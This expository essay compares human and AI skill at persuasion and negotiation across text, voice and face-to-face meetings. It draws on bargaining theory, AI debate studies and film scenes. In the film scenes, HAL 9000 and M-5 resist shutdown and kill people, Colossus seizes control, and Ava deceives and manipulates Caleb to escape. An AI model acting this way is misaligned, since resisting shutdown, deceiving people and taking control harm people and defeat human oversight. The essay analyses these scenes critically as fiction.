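# Negotiating with AI by text, by voice and in person: what fiction assumes and what tests show

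## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that hold conversations now argue about politics, sell products, raise money for charity and haggle over prices. Most run on large language models, programs that learn from very large quantities of text to reply in ordinary language. Research on how well these systems influence people has mainly used typed conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI moved people's opinions further than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did.

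But lawyers, salespeople and diplomats do much of their work aloud, often in the same room as the people they want to persuade, and films and television usually stage contests between humans and machines that way too. An AI's lead in typed conversation may not carry over to these settings. People in a room can use their voice and face and stake their reputation, which might make up for their disadvantage in text. Or the AI might keep its lead because its arguments are just as good when spoken. Hackenburg and colleagues write that people may turn out more or less persuasive when they speak or meet, and that experienced salespeople and negotiators, whom they did not test, may do better than the people they did.

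The question is whether people keep an advantage over AI when the exchange moves from text to voice or to meeting in person. Much of the confusion about this comes from words like "win" and "persuade", which mean different things in a debate and in a negotiation.

### Who decides the outcome

Persuasion is changing what another person believes or does by communicating with them. Even a brilliant argument fails if it doesn't change the beliefs or actions of the person it is meant to persuade, the persuadee. This is why the philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Informal Logic*, holds that a persuader must argue from premises the persuadee already accepts. Researchers typically ask persuadees to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and report the change in percentage points, each equal to one point on that scale. Sometimes they count an action, such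 as a donation.

A debate is a contest of arguments in which a judge or an audience picks the winner. The opponent has no vote and may leave with the same view as before. Walton argues that because the purpose is to impress whoever picks the winner, a fallacy or a personal attack can be a good tactic, and looking reasonable matters more than being reasonable. A judge can also award the round to a side whose conclusion she rejects, because it argued better. Debate is harder to distinguish from persuasion when audience members vote by their own opinion of the motion. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, therefore treat debate as a hybrid of persuasion and quarrel, conducted in front of a third party whom both sides hope to influence.

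Negotiation is an exchange in which parties with partly opposed interests try to reach terms that each of them may refuse, with no outsider deciding the outcome. Someone who concedes a point in a discussion accepts that it is true, but a seller who takes ten pounds off the price has accepted nothing about what the goods are worth. He has made a trade and expects something in return. For that reason, Walton and Macagno say that persuasion may be secondary or irrelevant to a negotiation.

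Real conversations shift between these. A lawyer is debating when she addresses a jury and negotiating when she phones the other side that evening to settle the case. Walton describes a divorcing couple who begin by bargaining over custody and then discuss which parent would look after the children better. Each then has to convince the other, and Walton thinks this kind of shift is often good. Walton and Macagno describe a builder who wants to lay foundations two feet deep and reminds the owner of his own earlier concession on the steel girders. The owner would be foolish to trade, so he asks what the safety standards require, and they stop haggling until someone finds out.

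So a good record in one activity is weak evidence of skill in another. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) made this point in *An Essay on Bargaining*, long before anyone could test it on a machine. He wrote that intelligence and skill in debate are "by no means universal advantages in bargaining situations" and can even be a handicap, because a sophisticated negotiator finds it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one.

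### A price negotiation in numbers

Suppose a woman is selling a bicycle. A shop has offered her £80 for it, so she will accept no less than £80 from anyone else. A man who wants it can buy an equally good one across town for £100, so he will pay no more than £100. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept before walking away. In *More Terms in Negotiation*, a teaching note from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mary Rowe places a party's limit at the point where its best option without a deal becomes preferable to continuing to negotiate.

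They settle at £95. A party's surplus is the gain that the deal gives it over its reservation value:

- seller: 95 − 80 = 15
- buyer: 100 − 95 = 5
- joint surplus, the sum for both: 15 + 5 = 20

At any other price between £80 and £100 the joint surplus would still be £20. The price only divides it.

We can't tell from the seller's three-quarters share of the gain whether she was the better talker. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Abhinay Muthoo (2000) describes a house sale in which the owner would accept £50,000 and the buyer would pay £70,000. If both are equally impatient, he expects them to settle around £60,000. If the buyer desperately needs somewhere to live and the owner is in no hurry, the price rises to about £69,000, and neither has to argue well for this to happen. The bicycle's buyer may likewise have accepted a higher price because he needed it by Monday.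 Alternatives matter too. If the shop had offered the seller £90, the joint surplus would have been £10, and the same price of £95 would have split it evenly.

Talk can still move the price a good deal within the range, because neither party knows the other's limit. If the seller convinces the buyer that she will not go below £95, he pays it, since that is better for him than losing the bicycle. As Schelling explains, one side makes the final concession because it believes that the other will not. The seller has changed what the buyer believes about her, but his own limit is still £100.

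Eloquence can win agreement to a price outside the range only by changing what a party believes or wants. At £105 the buyer is £5 worse off than if he crosses town, however charming the seller is. Suppose she tells him that the other bicycle needs a £15 repair. If he believes her, he reckons that bicycle would cost him £115, so his reservation value rises to £115 and he sees a surplus of £10 in buying hers at £105. Or she might get him to care that a local craftsman built the frame, so that he would pay more for it. In both cases she has persuaded him in the course of a negotiation. If the story about the repair was false, he has a surplus of £10 by his own estimate but a loss of £5 in fact, so anyone who scores the negotiation has to choose which to count. An experimenter who gives each side a fixed limit and pays by the result removes most of this persuasion from the bargaining being measured.

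If the seller had wanted at least £110, the two limits would not have overlapped. Rowe notes that the buyer and seller would then not have settled unless one of them changed their reservation point.

Limits can also move without any persuasion about the goods. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can only accept $16,000 or refuse to sell to him. An agent with strict instructions from a board that will not meet for months is in a similarly strong position. Being hard to reach can also help, because a bargainer who cannot receive messages cannot be deterred from making his own commitment by learning of the other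 side's. This suggests that a fuller means of communication does not always favour the person who uses it.

Besides winning a larger share, a negotiator can be good at closing deals and at increasing the joint surplus. If the seller holds out for £99 and the buyer leaves, she goes back to the shop with a surplus of zero. The joint surplus can rise above £20 if they discuss more than the price. Rowe recommends looking for items that the parties value differently, such as curtains that a house seller does not want and a buyer does. Suppose keeping the bicycle until Sunday is worth £6 to the seller and the delay costs the buyer £1. They agree on Sunday and a price of £92. She gains 12 + 6 = 18, he gains 8 − 1 = 7, and both do better than they did at £95. To find that deal, one of them had to ask what the other needed the bicycle for. The result of a comparison between human and AI negotiators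 can therefore depend on whether it counts each side's own surplus, the joint surplus or the number of deals that close.

### What each channel carries

A channel is the medium of an exchange, which here means text, voice, video or a meeting in person. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, compared media by properties such as whether the parties can hear each other, see each other and send messages at the same time. Their comparison, rearranged around what a persuader or negotiator might use, is roughly as follows, with "text" meaning live chat.

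| Channel | Words | Tone | Fine timing | Interruption | Face | Physical presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | yes, and they stay on the screen | no | little | depends on the software | no | no |
| Voice | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Video | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| In person | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Text and voice differ in timing. On the telephone, a listener can say "okay" during a pause to show understanding without interrupting. In typed chat, the same word arrives late or in the middle of something else. The reader of an email doesn't notice if it took an hour to write, but a few seconds of silence after an offer on the telephone can sound like reluctance. Two people in a room can see each other's faces and also what the other is looking at and doing, which video often hides.

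The table shows what each step away from text adds, but text also has advantages that speech lacks. A reader can go back over an argument, and the writer of an email or letter can redraft it in private before sending it. Clark and Brennan observe that speakers, under pressure to keep going, choose simpler constructions and put up with imperfect ones. They add that listening is generally easier than reading, except perhaps when the matter is complicated or abstract. For people, speaking is also faster than typing, and they use more words to get something done when they talk.

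These observations concern how two people make sure they have understood each other, a process called grounding. They do not establish who gains the advantage. They also concern the effort that communication takes for humans. A slow typist saves a lot of effort by telephoning, but that benefit does not apply to a program that writes a page in a second.

### Three claims about speech

People who expect humans to hold their own outside text may have any of three claims in mind:

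1. People do better in speech than they do in text.
2. AI's lead over people shrinks in speech.
3. People beat AI in speech.

Only the last describes a human edge, which means that human persuaders or negotiators get a better result than AI on the same task in the same channel. Some invented figures illustrate how much the claims differ. Each number is an average change in persuadees' attitudes, in percentage points. The text results are the same in every row, with 8 for people and 14 for AI, so AI leads by 6.

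| Invented case | People in speech | AI in speech | AI's lead in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| People improve, and so does AI | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| People stay level, AI drops | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Both drop, AI much further | 7 | 5 | −2 |

In the top row, people are more persuasive in speech than in text, but AI's lead does not shrink. In the middle row, AI loses two thirds of its lead and still wins. Only the bottom row shows a human edge, and there people do worse in speech than in text. Because AI starts ahead, its lead must shrink before people can have an edge, but people don't have to improve for this to happen if AI gets worse by enough.

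Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. An experiment in which people persuade other people, some by telephone and some by chat, bears on the first claim but not the other two, because it includes no AI. Testing the second takes people and AI in both channels, on the same task, so that the gap between them can be compared across channels. The third needs only one channel, but people and AI must both work in it under the same conditions. In a negotiation, those conditions include the limits on each side, because getting £95 from a buyer in a hurry is not the same achievement as getting it from a patient one. A tie in speech would support the idea that AI's lead has shrunk, but it would not show that people have an edge.

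## How films and television stage bargaining with a machine

Screenwriters have staged spoken contests between people and computers since the 1960s. Four well-known scenes, three made between 1968 and 1970 and one in 2014, cover a good range of these contests. In each, a person and a machine have goals that are hard to reconcile, and at least one tries to persuade the other. The scenes differ in who can hurt whom and in how much each side can see of the other.

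### Bowman and HAL

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. HAL reports that part of the antenna is about to fail. The astronaut Dave Bowman fetches the part and finds nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth indicates that HAL has made an error. Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole shut themselves in a small pod, where HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect HAL if he is wrong. HAL follows the conversation by reading their lips through the window. He then kills Poole during a spacewalk. While Bowman is outside trying to rescue Poole, HAL turns off the life support of the three crew members in suspended animation.

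In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the bargaining begins when Bowman returns in his pod and asks HAL to open the doors. Bowman wants to get in, while HAL wants to continue the mission and stay switched on. They talk by radio, so Bowman can judge HAL only by his voice, which stays calm throughout. HAL knows more than Bowman expects. When Bowman pretends not to know where HAL got the idea that he would be disconnected, HAL says he read Bowman's lips.

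After that Bowman has nothing to trade. HAL can't rely on a promise to leave it running in return for entry to the ship, because it has just caught him lying about that subject and he could break the promise once inside. So he stops arguing, opens the emergency airlock from outside and lets the air escaping from his pod blow him across the vacuum without a helmet.

Bowman now has the advantage. He enters the room that houses HAL's processors and starts disconnecting the memory. HAL admits to some poor decisions, promises to do better and says he is afraid, but Bowman does not stop.

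### Forbin and Colossus

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government puts a computer called Colossus in charge of its nuclear missiles. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two start giving orders to both governments. They have Guardian's designer shot as unnecessary but keep Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, as a prisoner. According to RetroZap's *Colossus*, Forbin has to install the cameras and microphones that monitor him, under threat of further missile launches.

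Forbin wants to stay in touch with the people plotting against Colossus. He can't threaten the machine, so he appeals to a need, claiming that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress and that they must have time alone. The two then haggle over how often. In the dialogue quoted by *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a tongue-in-cheek guide for would-be machine tyrants, Colossus asks how many times a week he requires a woman. Forbin says every night, and Colossus objects that it asked what he requires, not what he wants. In effect, Forbin has given his opening bid when Colossus asked for his reservation value. RetroZap puts the final figure at four visits a week.

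Besides the number of visits, *Colossus*, a critical essay on the film, describes Forbin and the computer negotiating the precise terms on which it may watch the couple's foreplay. Forbin gives up three nights a week and lets Colossus watch them undress. In exchange, he gets the one thing he needs, time in bed with no one listening. Like the seller who agreed to keep the bicycle until Sunday, he has found an issue that matters more to him than to the other side.

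Colossus can see and hear Forbin, but that doesn't help it much in checking his claim that he and Markham are lovers. Sci-fi interfaces (2019) describes Colossus as suspicious when it consents to his request, and the machine soon has the scientists build it better equipment, including cameras it can steer. By then Forbin and Markham have fallen in love, so the lie is becoming true.

Forbin gets his privacy, but it doesn't save him. Colossus orders the execution of the programmers who try to overload it. It has also noticed that the governments are secretly disarming its missiles, and it detonates two of the missiles, killing thousands of people. It then offers Forbin a world without war under its absolute rule. He answers "Never", but he has no way to enforce his refusal.

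### Kirk and the M-5

The *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" aired on 8 March 1968, less than a month before *2001* opened. The starship *Enterprise* is testing the M-5, a computer meant to run the ship with a crew of twenty. M-5 does well at first, but then it destroys an unmanned freighter, vaporises a crewman who tries to disconnect it and fires at full power on friendly ships in what was meant to be a war game, killing hundreds. A force field keeps the crew away from it. Captain Kirk has nothing to threaten it with and nothing to offer, so he can only talk to it. M-5 has no face, but it can hear him and has the ship's sensors.

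M-5's designer, Richard Daystrom, is the first to try reasoning with it. He copied patterns from his own mind into the computer, so the crew hope it may listen to him. In Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer*, a recap by Keith DeCandido, Daystrom tells M-5 that he built it to save lives but it is committing murder. He then begins a tirade about his career, and the first officer, Spock, knocks him out. Kirk's argument is almost the same. When M-5 says it must survive to protect people, Kirk replies that it has murdered people, and M-5 denies that this is possible. Kirk tells it to scan the *Excalibur*, a ship it has just crippled, and M-5 finds the whole crew dead. It then shuts itself down and lowers the shields, which Spock interprets as a sign of guilt.

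Kirk succeeds because M-5 already believes that murder is wrong. The official synopsis on TrekCore, a *Star Trek* fan site, traces this belief to Daystrom, who would abhor murder. Kirk therefore starts from a premise that the other side accepts, as Walton asks of any persuader. The scan then supplies the fact M-5 lacked. If M-5 had thought its survival justified the deaths, the same speech would have failed.

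A critical essay, *Star Trek (1966-69)*, instead credits "distinctly human intuition" with saving the day, against a computer that takes its instructions too literally. That describes the argument with M-5 poorly, since the argument is plain logic backed by a sensor reading, but it suits the next scene better. The other ships now have permission to destroy the *Enterprise*, and Kirk's communications are down. He cuts all power and lets the ship drift, gambling that their commander, Commodore Wesley, won't fire on a defenceless vessel. Wesley calls off the attack. In a line quoted in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, the ship's doctor, McCoy, says compassion is the one thing no machine ever had, and perhaps what keeps men ahead. Wesley's mercy supports that claim, but M-5's strong remorse a few minutes earlier counts against it.

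### Ava and Caleb

Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) is the only one of these works in which the machine has a human face and meets the person it is dealing with. Caleb, a young programmer, spends a week at the remote home of his employer, Nathan, who has built a robot called Ava. Caleb must interview her and judge whether she really thinks. Nathan keeps her locked in an apartment, and she wants to leave. According to Scientific American, she faces an "upgrade" if she fails the test, and seems to know it. Caleb discovers that Nathan means to wipe her memory whatever the result.

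Ava cannot force Caleb to do anything, but she can offer him affection and the hope of a life together outside. She can also cause power cuts that turn off Nathan's cameras, so she decides when she and Caleb can talk in private. Caleb can steal Nathan's security card and reprogram the doors.

Ava and Caleb can see and hear each other clearly, but this helps Ava far more. Film Comment's *Deep Focus* notes that she soon reads Caleb more quickly than he reads her. She tells him she can see his attraction in his "micro-expressions", the tiny movements of his face, and he worries that living with her would be like living with a lie detector. He never works out whether her feelings are real. By the time Nathan tells him she has been pretending, Caleb has already changed the system so that the doors will open in the next power cut. Ava gets out, kills Nathan with the help of another robot and leaves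 Caleb locked in the house.

Her talent for reading faces is only one possible reason for this. Nathan chose Caleb because his emotional profile made him likely to help her. Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)* points out that Nathan built that profile from Caleb's internet searches. Caleb also carried out his half of the bargain first. Once the doors were open, Ava needed nothing more from him, and he had no way to hold her to her half.

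### Four hypotheses

If these plots were claims about real people and real machines, they would amount to something like this:

1. People win by exposing a contradiction in the machine's position.
2. People read motives that machines miss.
3. Machines read faces and voices better than people do.
4. Leverage decides more than talk.

Fiction has long assumed that a contradiction can defeat a machine. Robots on 1960s television said "does not compute" and seized up, and Star Trek's Captain Kirk talked a murderous space probe called Nomad into destroying itself. To test the idea, some negotiators could point out an inconsistency in an AI's position while others made the same demand without doing so. The results would support the idea only if the first group got better terms, and if the difference was larger than when negotiators tried the same thing on a human opponent. Getting the AI to admit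 the inconsistency would not be enough, because a seller can concede an argument without lowering the price. Kirk's argument would have worked just as well typed, so the idea gives no reason to expect people to do better in speech than in text.

The scenes give only mixed support to the idea that people are better at reading motives. Forbin conceals a motive, which is a different skill from reading one. Kirk reads Wesley correctly, but Wesley is human. Caleb, who has the best view of the three, gets Ava wrong. An experiment would have to test concealing and reading separately. To test concealment, negotiators could tell AI and human opponents the same false story of urgent need, and the experimenter could compare how much each concedes in response. To test reading, people and AI could try to infer from the same conversation what an opponent cares about most.

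HAL and Ava both read faces, but they learn different things from them. HAL reads Bowman and Poole's lips, which gives him roughly the transcript he would have had if they had typed their plan to him. Ava infers feelings that Caleb hasn't told her about. Only Ava's ability could make a machine a stronger negotiator in person than by text. If real AIs have it, seeing the other party should improve their results more than it improves a human's. That would count against the hope that people gain an advantage by meeting in person. Of the four people in these scenes, only Caleb meets his machine face to face, and he is the most completely deceived.

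Leverage is harder to judge from memory because audiences remember speeches better than bargaining positions. The table lists seven appeals in the four scenes and shows who controlled what the other side needed.

| Appeal | Who controls what the other needs | Who gets their way |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman asks HAL to open the doors | HAL | HAL |
| HAL begs Bowman to stop | Bowman | Bowman |
| Forbin asks Colossus for privacy | Colossus | Forbin, in part |
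| Daystrom reasons with M-5 | M-5 | M-5 |
| Kirk reasons with M-5 | M-5 | Kirk |
| Ava wins Caleb's help to escape | Caleb | Ava |
| Caleb begs Ava to let him out | Ava | Ava |

The stronger party prevails in four of the seven cases. In two of the other three, the weaker party gets its way by deceiving the stronger one, and only Kirk succeeds with an honest argument. A researcher could test the effect of leverage by giving negotiators better or worse alternatives to a deal. If the hypothesis is right, changing those alternatives should affect the outcome more than replacing a human negotiator with an AI does.

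### Why a plot is not a result

Treating that table as data would be a mistake, for reasons the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He noticed that people discussing AI would bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if these films were historical cases. But a writer invented the events in these films and chose them because they make a good story. Even someone who knows that a film is invented may start from its version of the future and then fail to move far enough away from it.

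In "The Ultimate Computer", Daystrom and Kirk put nearly the same case to the same machine within minutes of each other, and only Kirk succeeds. In an experiment, we might look to Kirk's calmer delivery or his request for a scan to explain the difference, but in the episode the script determined both results. *Star Trek* was a weekly series, so Kirk and his ship had to be available for the next episode, while *Colossus* was a single film, so its machine could win. We can't tell from either ending how often a real computer would give way to a good argument.

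Vivid detail also makes it harder to judge how likely a film's events are. A viewer who has watched Ava study Caleb's face can easily imagine a machine doing it, and may take this as a sign that it is likely. But the plot works only if Nathan picks a lonely young man, Ava can cut the power, and Caleb gets hold of the card and changes the doors before Nathan stops him. Each added condition makes the story more convincing but the whole sequence less probable.

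Fiction is evidence about the people who write and watch it. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how cultures imagine AI, examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, the hope that machines will free people from work comes with the fear that they will make people obsolete, and the hope of dominance through powerful machines with the fear of an uprising. The scenes here fit that pattern closely. Before M-5 kills anyone, Wesley jokingly calls Kirk "Captain Dunsel", a cadets' word for a part that serves no purpose, and Kirk walks off the bridge. Viewers worried about their own jobs have good reason to enjoy watching him out-argue the computer. That helps explain why such scenes exist. It is also a reason to be wary of them,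 because a story that eases a common fear will seem plausible whether or not it is accurate.

### What a text experiment can leave out

The scenes are more useful for suggesting variables to test. In an ordinary typed experiment, both sides see the same transcript and little else. In *2001* and *Ex Machina*, the outcome depends on what one side observes without the other knowing. Bowman and Poole think they are alone, and so do Caleb and Ava during the power cuts, although Nathan is watching them through a battery-powered camera. An AI that can see video might likewise notice things its opponent never meant to disclose. An experimenter would have to decide whether to allow this and whether to tell the human.

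How well the parties know each other also matters. Ava has several days of conversation to win Caleb's trust, and Kirk's gamble depends on what he knows of Wesley. Strangers who chat once for ten minutes have no such history, and they usually know nothing about each other beforehand, whereas Nathan had Caleb's search records. A study could vary how often the parties meet and what each learns about the other in advance. Doing this in both text and speech would help separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of the channel.

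Some of the most important moves in these stories are actions rather than messages. Caleb loses because he has to act first and trust Ava to keep her side of the deal. That risk disappears when an experimenter pays both parties automatically as soon as they agree. Kirk saves his ship by turning off its power and letting Wesley draw his own conclusion, but in a text chat the other party would probably mistake the same silence for a lost connection.

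## Formal debate: the spoken match of 2019 and the written rounds since

The nearest real counterpart to Kirk's argument with M-5 was a live debate in San Francisco on 11 February 2019, though there an audience chose the winner. IBM had spent about seven years building Project Debater to argue live against a champion. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championships and the 2012 European universities champion.

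### The preschool match

The motion was "We should subsidize preschool". The organisers assigned Project Debater to argue for it and Natarajan to argue against it, and gave both the topic 15 minutes before the start. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports that the audience was about 800 people and that neither side could use the internet.

*An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the format as a simplified version of the parliamentary style that university debaters use. Each side gave an opening speech of up to four minutes, a second speech of the same length and a closing statement of up to two minutes. Project Debater spoke first in every round, so Natarajan gave the final speech. The audience voted on the motion before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

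The machine appeared as a tall black screen with a female voice. It began by telling Natarajan that he held the world record for debate wins but had probably never debated a machine. IBM's staff told the audience that they had scripted this greeting, which the Los Angeles Times (2019) called cheeky. In the rest of its speech, the machine cited research showing that children who attend preschool do better later in life, and argued that subsidies would help the poorest families. Natarajan replied that subsidies were a "politically motivated giveaway" to middle-class parents, many of whom already paid for preschool, and that governments with limited budgets could spend the money better elsewhere.

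Slonim and colleagues built the system from four parts. One searched an archive of about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences relevant to the motion and worked out which side each sentence supported. Another held general arguments that people had written or edited. For example, the system could use the stock argument that bans create black markets in a debate about banning almost anything.

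While the system was preparing, its rebuttal part compiled a list of claims that Natarajan might make. During the debate, IBM's Watson software turned his speech into text, and a neural network divided the text into sentences and added punctuation. The system then checked which of the expected claims he had made and looked up a response to each. It could also react to certain loaded words, such as "harmful", with replies that its developers had written in advance.

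The last part removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and fitted them into a template for each speech. A speech synthesiser designed for argumentative material then read the result aloud. The system worked from a transcript of what Natarajan said, so any meaning in his tone or pauses was lost before it chose its reply.

The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019) reports that support for subsidies, the machine's side, fell from 79% before the debate to 62% after it, while opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won. The remaining 8% were undecided both times. But in another poll, 58% of the audience said Project Debater had done more to enrich their knowledge of the subject, against 20% for Natarajan. Many people evidently learned more from the machine without being persuaded by it.

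### Why Natarajan's win is hard to interpret

Natarajan, the human debater, won and was the better speaker, but his delivery may not be why he won. TechTarget's *IBM's Project Debater loses debate but shows off AI prowess* (2019), a report from the hall, describes the machine's voice as far too monotone, with an irregular cadence, and contrasts its clunky transitions with Natarajan's smooth rhetoric. According to Government Technology, project leader Noam Slonim said on stage that the machine's rhetorical skills were not at Natarajan's level.

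But the arguments differed as well. Natarajan raised the problem of limited budgets several times, and TechTarget's reporter thought the system largely failed to answer it. One would expect this weakness in a program that looks for claims on a prepared list, and a better voice would not have fixed it. The audience heard the weaker delivery and the weaker rebuttal together, so the vote cannot show how much each affected the result.

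Slonim and colleagues also tested Project Debater's speeches as text. Online workers read opening speeches on 78 motions, some by the system and some by human experts, without knowing which were which, and fifteen workers rated each speech. Project Debater came close to the experts but scored significantly lower. This suggests that its voice was not its only weakness, although opening speeches involve no rebuttal and the experts' speeches were also read rather than heard.

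Some of the system's mistakes would have been awkward by text, by voice or in person. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, it included arguments about livestock. It also ran short of material when the newspaper archive had little on a topic. The team's own staff scored its performance on a separate set of motions. Its speeches totalled an average of 793 words per motion on the lowest-scoring motions, compared with 1,496 on the highest-scoring ones.

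The assigned sides may also have affected the result. It may be easier to argue against spending public money than for it, or speaking last may have helped Natarajan. To find out, IBM would have had to repeat the debate with the roles reversed, preferably before a different audience. The San Francisco audience was largely journalists, software engineers and others from the technology industry, who may not judge a talking computer as the general public would.

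Another problem is that 79% of the audience already sided with Project Debater in the starting vote, so it could gain at most 21 percentage points, while Natarajan could gain 87. Slonim and colleagues give this as a limitation of the scoring, but limited room to gain does not by itself explain why Project Debater lost 17 points.

Some arithmetic shows how a lopsided start could produce such a loss. Suppose each speaker won over exactly a quarter of the people who began on the other side, and nobody else changed their vote:

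- Natarajan wins a quarter of 79, or 19.75 points.
- Project Debater wins a quarter of 13, or 3.25 points.
- The net shift to Natarajan is 19.75 − 3.25 = 16.5 points.

Support for subsidies would then fall to 62.5% and opposition would rise to 29.5%, almost exactly the real result, even though each speaker had converted the same share of the other side's supporters. The totals would look much the same if Natarajan had won over 17% of the audience from the machine's side and lost none of his own supporters. Telling these cases apart would require a record of how each person voted both times.

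Two earlier matches, which IBM held before a smaller audience in June 2018 against the Israeli debaters Noa Ovadia and Dan Zafrir, add a little evidence. Scientific American reports that Project Debater won one and almost tied the other. After the Ovadia match, the audience again thought that the machine had told them more about the topic (Synced, 2019). So although Project Debater lost its most famous spoken debate, it had already beaten one expert aloud, with the same general design and long before today's language models. By November 2019, IBM was demonstrating the system as an assistant to two teams of human debaters at the Cambridge Union (Fortune, 2019).

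### An even contest in writing

Large language models made most of Project Debater's machinery unnecessary. A single model can now write an opening speech, follow the opponent's case and reply to points that nobody listed in advance. Developers still sometimes divide the work. The system in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) has separate AI agents to search, analyse, write and review, but each can draw on a general ability to use language, which Project Debater lacked.

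*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison than IBM's three matches. Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns and followed the Oxford style, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Five independent raters judged each debate without being told who was who, picking a winner and scoring both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 aspects of quality.

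The model won 51.2% of the time. This is presumably its share of the raters' individual verdicts, or 256 out of 500, since a count of the 100 debates would give a whole-number percentage. Even if all those verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be more than four percentage points either way, so it is fair to call the two sides about equal.

The model had the sixth-highest average performance score of 21 debaters, the other 20 of whom were people. Its exact rank deserves less weight than the overall result, because each person took part in only about five debates and one unlucky motion could have moved them several places.

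The raters almost certainly read these debates rather than heard them, because Llama 3.1 produces text and a synthetic voice alongside a human one would have revealed which debater was the AI. The study is therefore good evidence about written arguments, while the 2019 match tested arguments and voices together.

The model generally scored higher than people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. They scored equally on most of the substantive qualities, including convincingness, evidence and originality. Belluzzo and colleagues' summary lists no quality on which people scored higher.

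However, a high score for confidence in writing may not carry over to speech. Readers can infer confidence from firm sentences with few qualifications, but listeners also hear hesitation and emphasis. Project Debater, for example, delivered fluent sentences in a flat voice. People might do better against AI on these qualities when they speak, or a model with a good synthetic voice might keep its lead.

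Belluzzo and colleagues also asked raters for their opinions before and after each debate. Opinions tended to move towards the side that the rater had chosen as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it. However, a rater may have named a side the winner because it had changed her mind. The raters were also spectators, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues studied one-to-one text conversations in which AI and elite debaters tried to persuade the people they were talking to.

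Llama 3.1 was already an old model when the study appeared in May 2026. Newer models would probably do better in the same format, so the tie is less reassuring for human debaters than it looks.

### DeepDebater's untested voice

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepDebater, which has both a voice and a face. It is designed for policy debate, an American school and college contest in which one team proposes a detailed plan and the other attacks it. A round has eight speeches, with periods of cross-examination in between. Debaters build their cases from "cards", long quotations from published sources with a short claim attached to each. Many of them practise "spreading", reading aloud at great speed, to get through all the evidence.

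DeepDebater builds its case from a database of more than three million cards that people have used in real tournaments. Teams of AI agents search the database, draft arguments and criticise one another's drafts. OpenAI's speech software then reads each finished speech aloud, and another program animates a portrait so that the lips and head move with the sound. A human can take over any speech or fill in for a whole team.

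The three experiments that Roush and colleagues report did not use this system's voice or face, though it seems well suited to testing whether people do better aloud.

In one test, five experienced debate coaches compared three arguments by DeepDebater with three that people had written on the same topic, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the system's arguments an average of 4.32 for quality and the human ones 3.65. They also judged the system more accurate and better at summarising its evidence. Roush and colleagues ran the experiment three times, but six arguments are a tiny sample, and the coaches were rating prepared material rather than a performance.

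In another experiment, DeepDebater took part in 20 simulated rounds. It attacked a human-written case in ten of them and defended its own case against a human-written attack in the other ten. It faced no live human opponent who could adapt when it found a weakness. Google's Gemini model judged each round from its transcript. DeepDebater won nine of the ten rounds in which it attacked and eight of the ten in which it defended, or 85% overall.

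In the remaining experiment, two other AI judges assessed the same 20 transcripts. Anthropic's Claude gave DeepDebater 80% of the rounds. The reported figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is 83%, which cannot be a simple count of wins in 20 rounds, because each win is worth five percentage points. The judges mostly agreed with one another, but this does not show whether human judges would agree with them. *Debatable Intelligence*, by Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, found that language models differ substantially from people in their overall judging of debate speeches.

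Gemini often cited DeepDebater's dense evidence and line-by-line replies when explaining its decisions. Specialist judges in policy debate also value these, but a general audience may not. The 2019 audience moved towards Natarajan even though it found the machine more informative. The word "superpersuasive" in the paper's title is therefore premature. The results are encouraging for DeepDebater's written cases, but the tests had no human listeners and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

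*PolyDebate* (2026) is a practice system in which learners of English debate aloud with an AI opponent and then receive feedback on their words, voice, facial expressions and posture. Its developers argue that text-only evaluation loses important evidence about delivery. The system uses that evidence to coach the human speaker, not to compare an expert with an AI in front of an audience.

### Debating without devices

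Debate organisers, meanwhile, have been keeping out electronic help. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) bans laptops, tablets, phones and smartwatches during debates and while teams prepare for impromptu rounds. Before preparing for an impromptu round, debaters hand their devices to a coach or team manager. Speakers must time themselves with a basic stopwatch. The rules exempt debaters who physically cannot take notes by hand, and debates that move online because someone is in isolation.

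The Reagan Foundation has similar rules for its 2026 school debate series in the United States. Students may use a phone as a timer, but their speeches and research must be on paper. The Australasian and Asian university championships in the British parliamentary format fully banned devices this year, and the world championships plan to follow.

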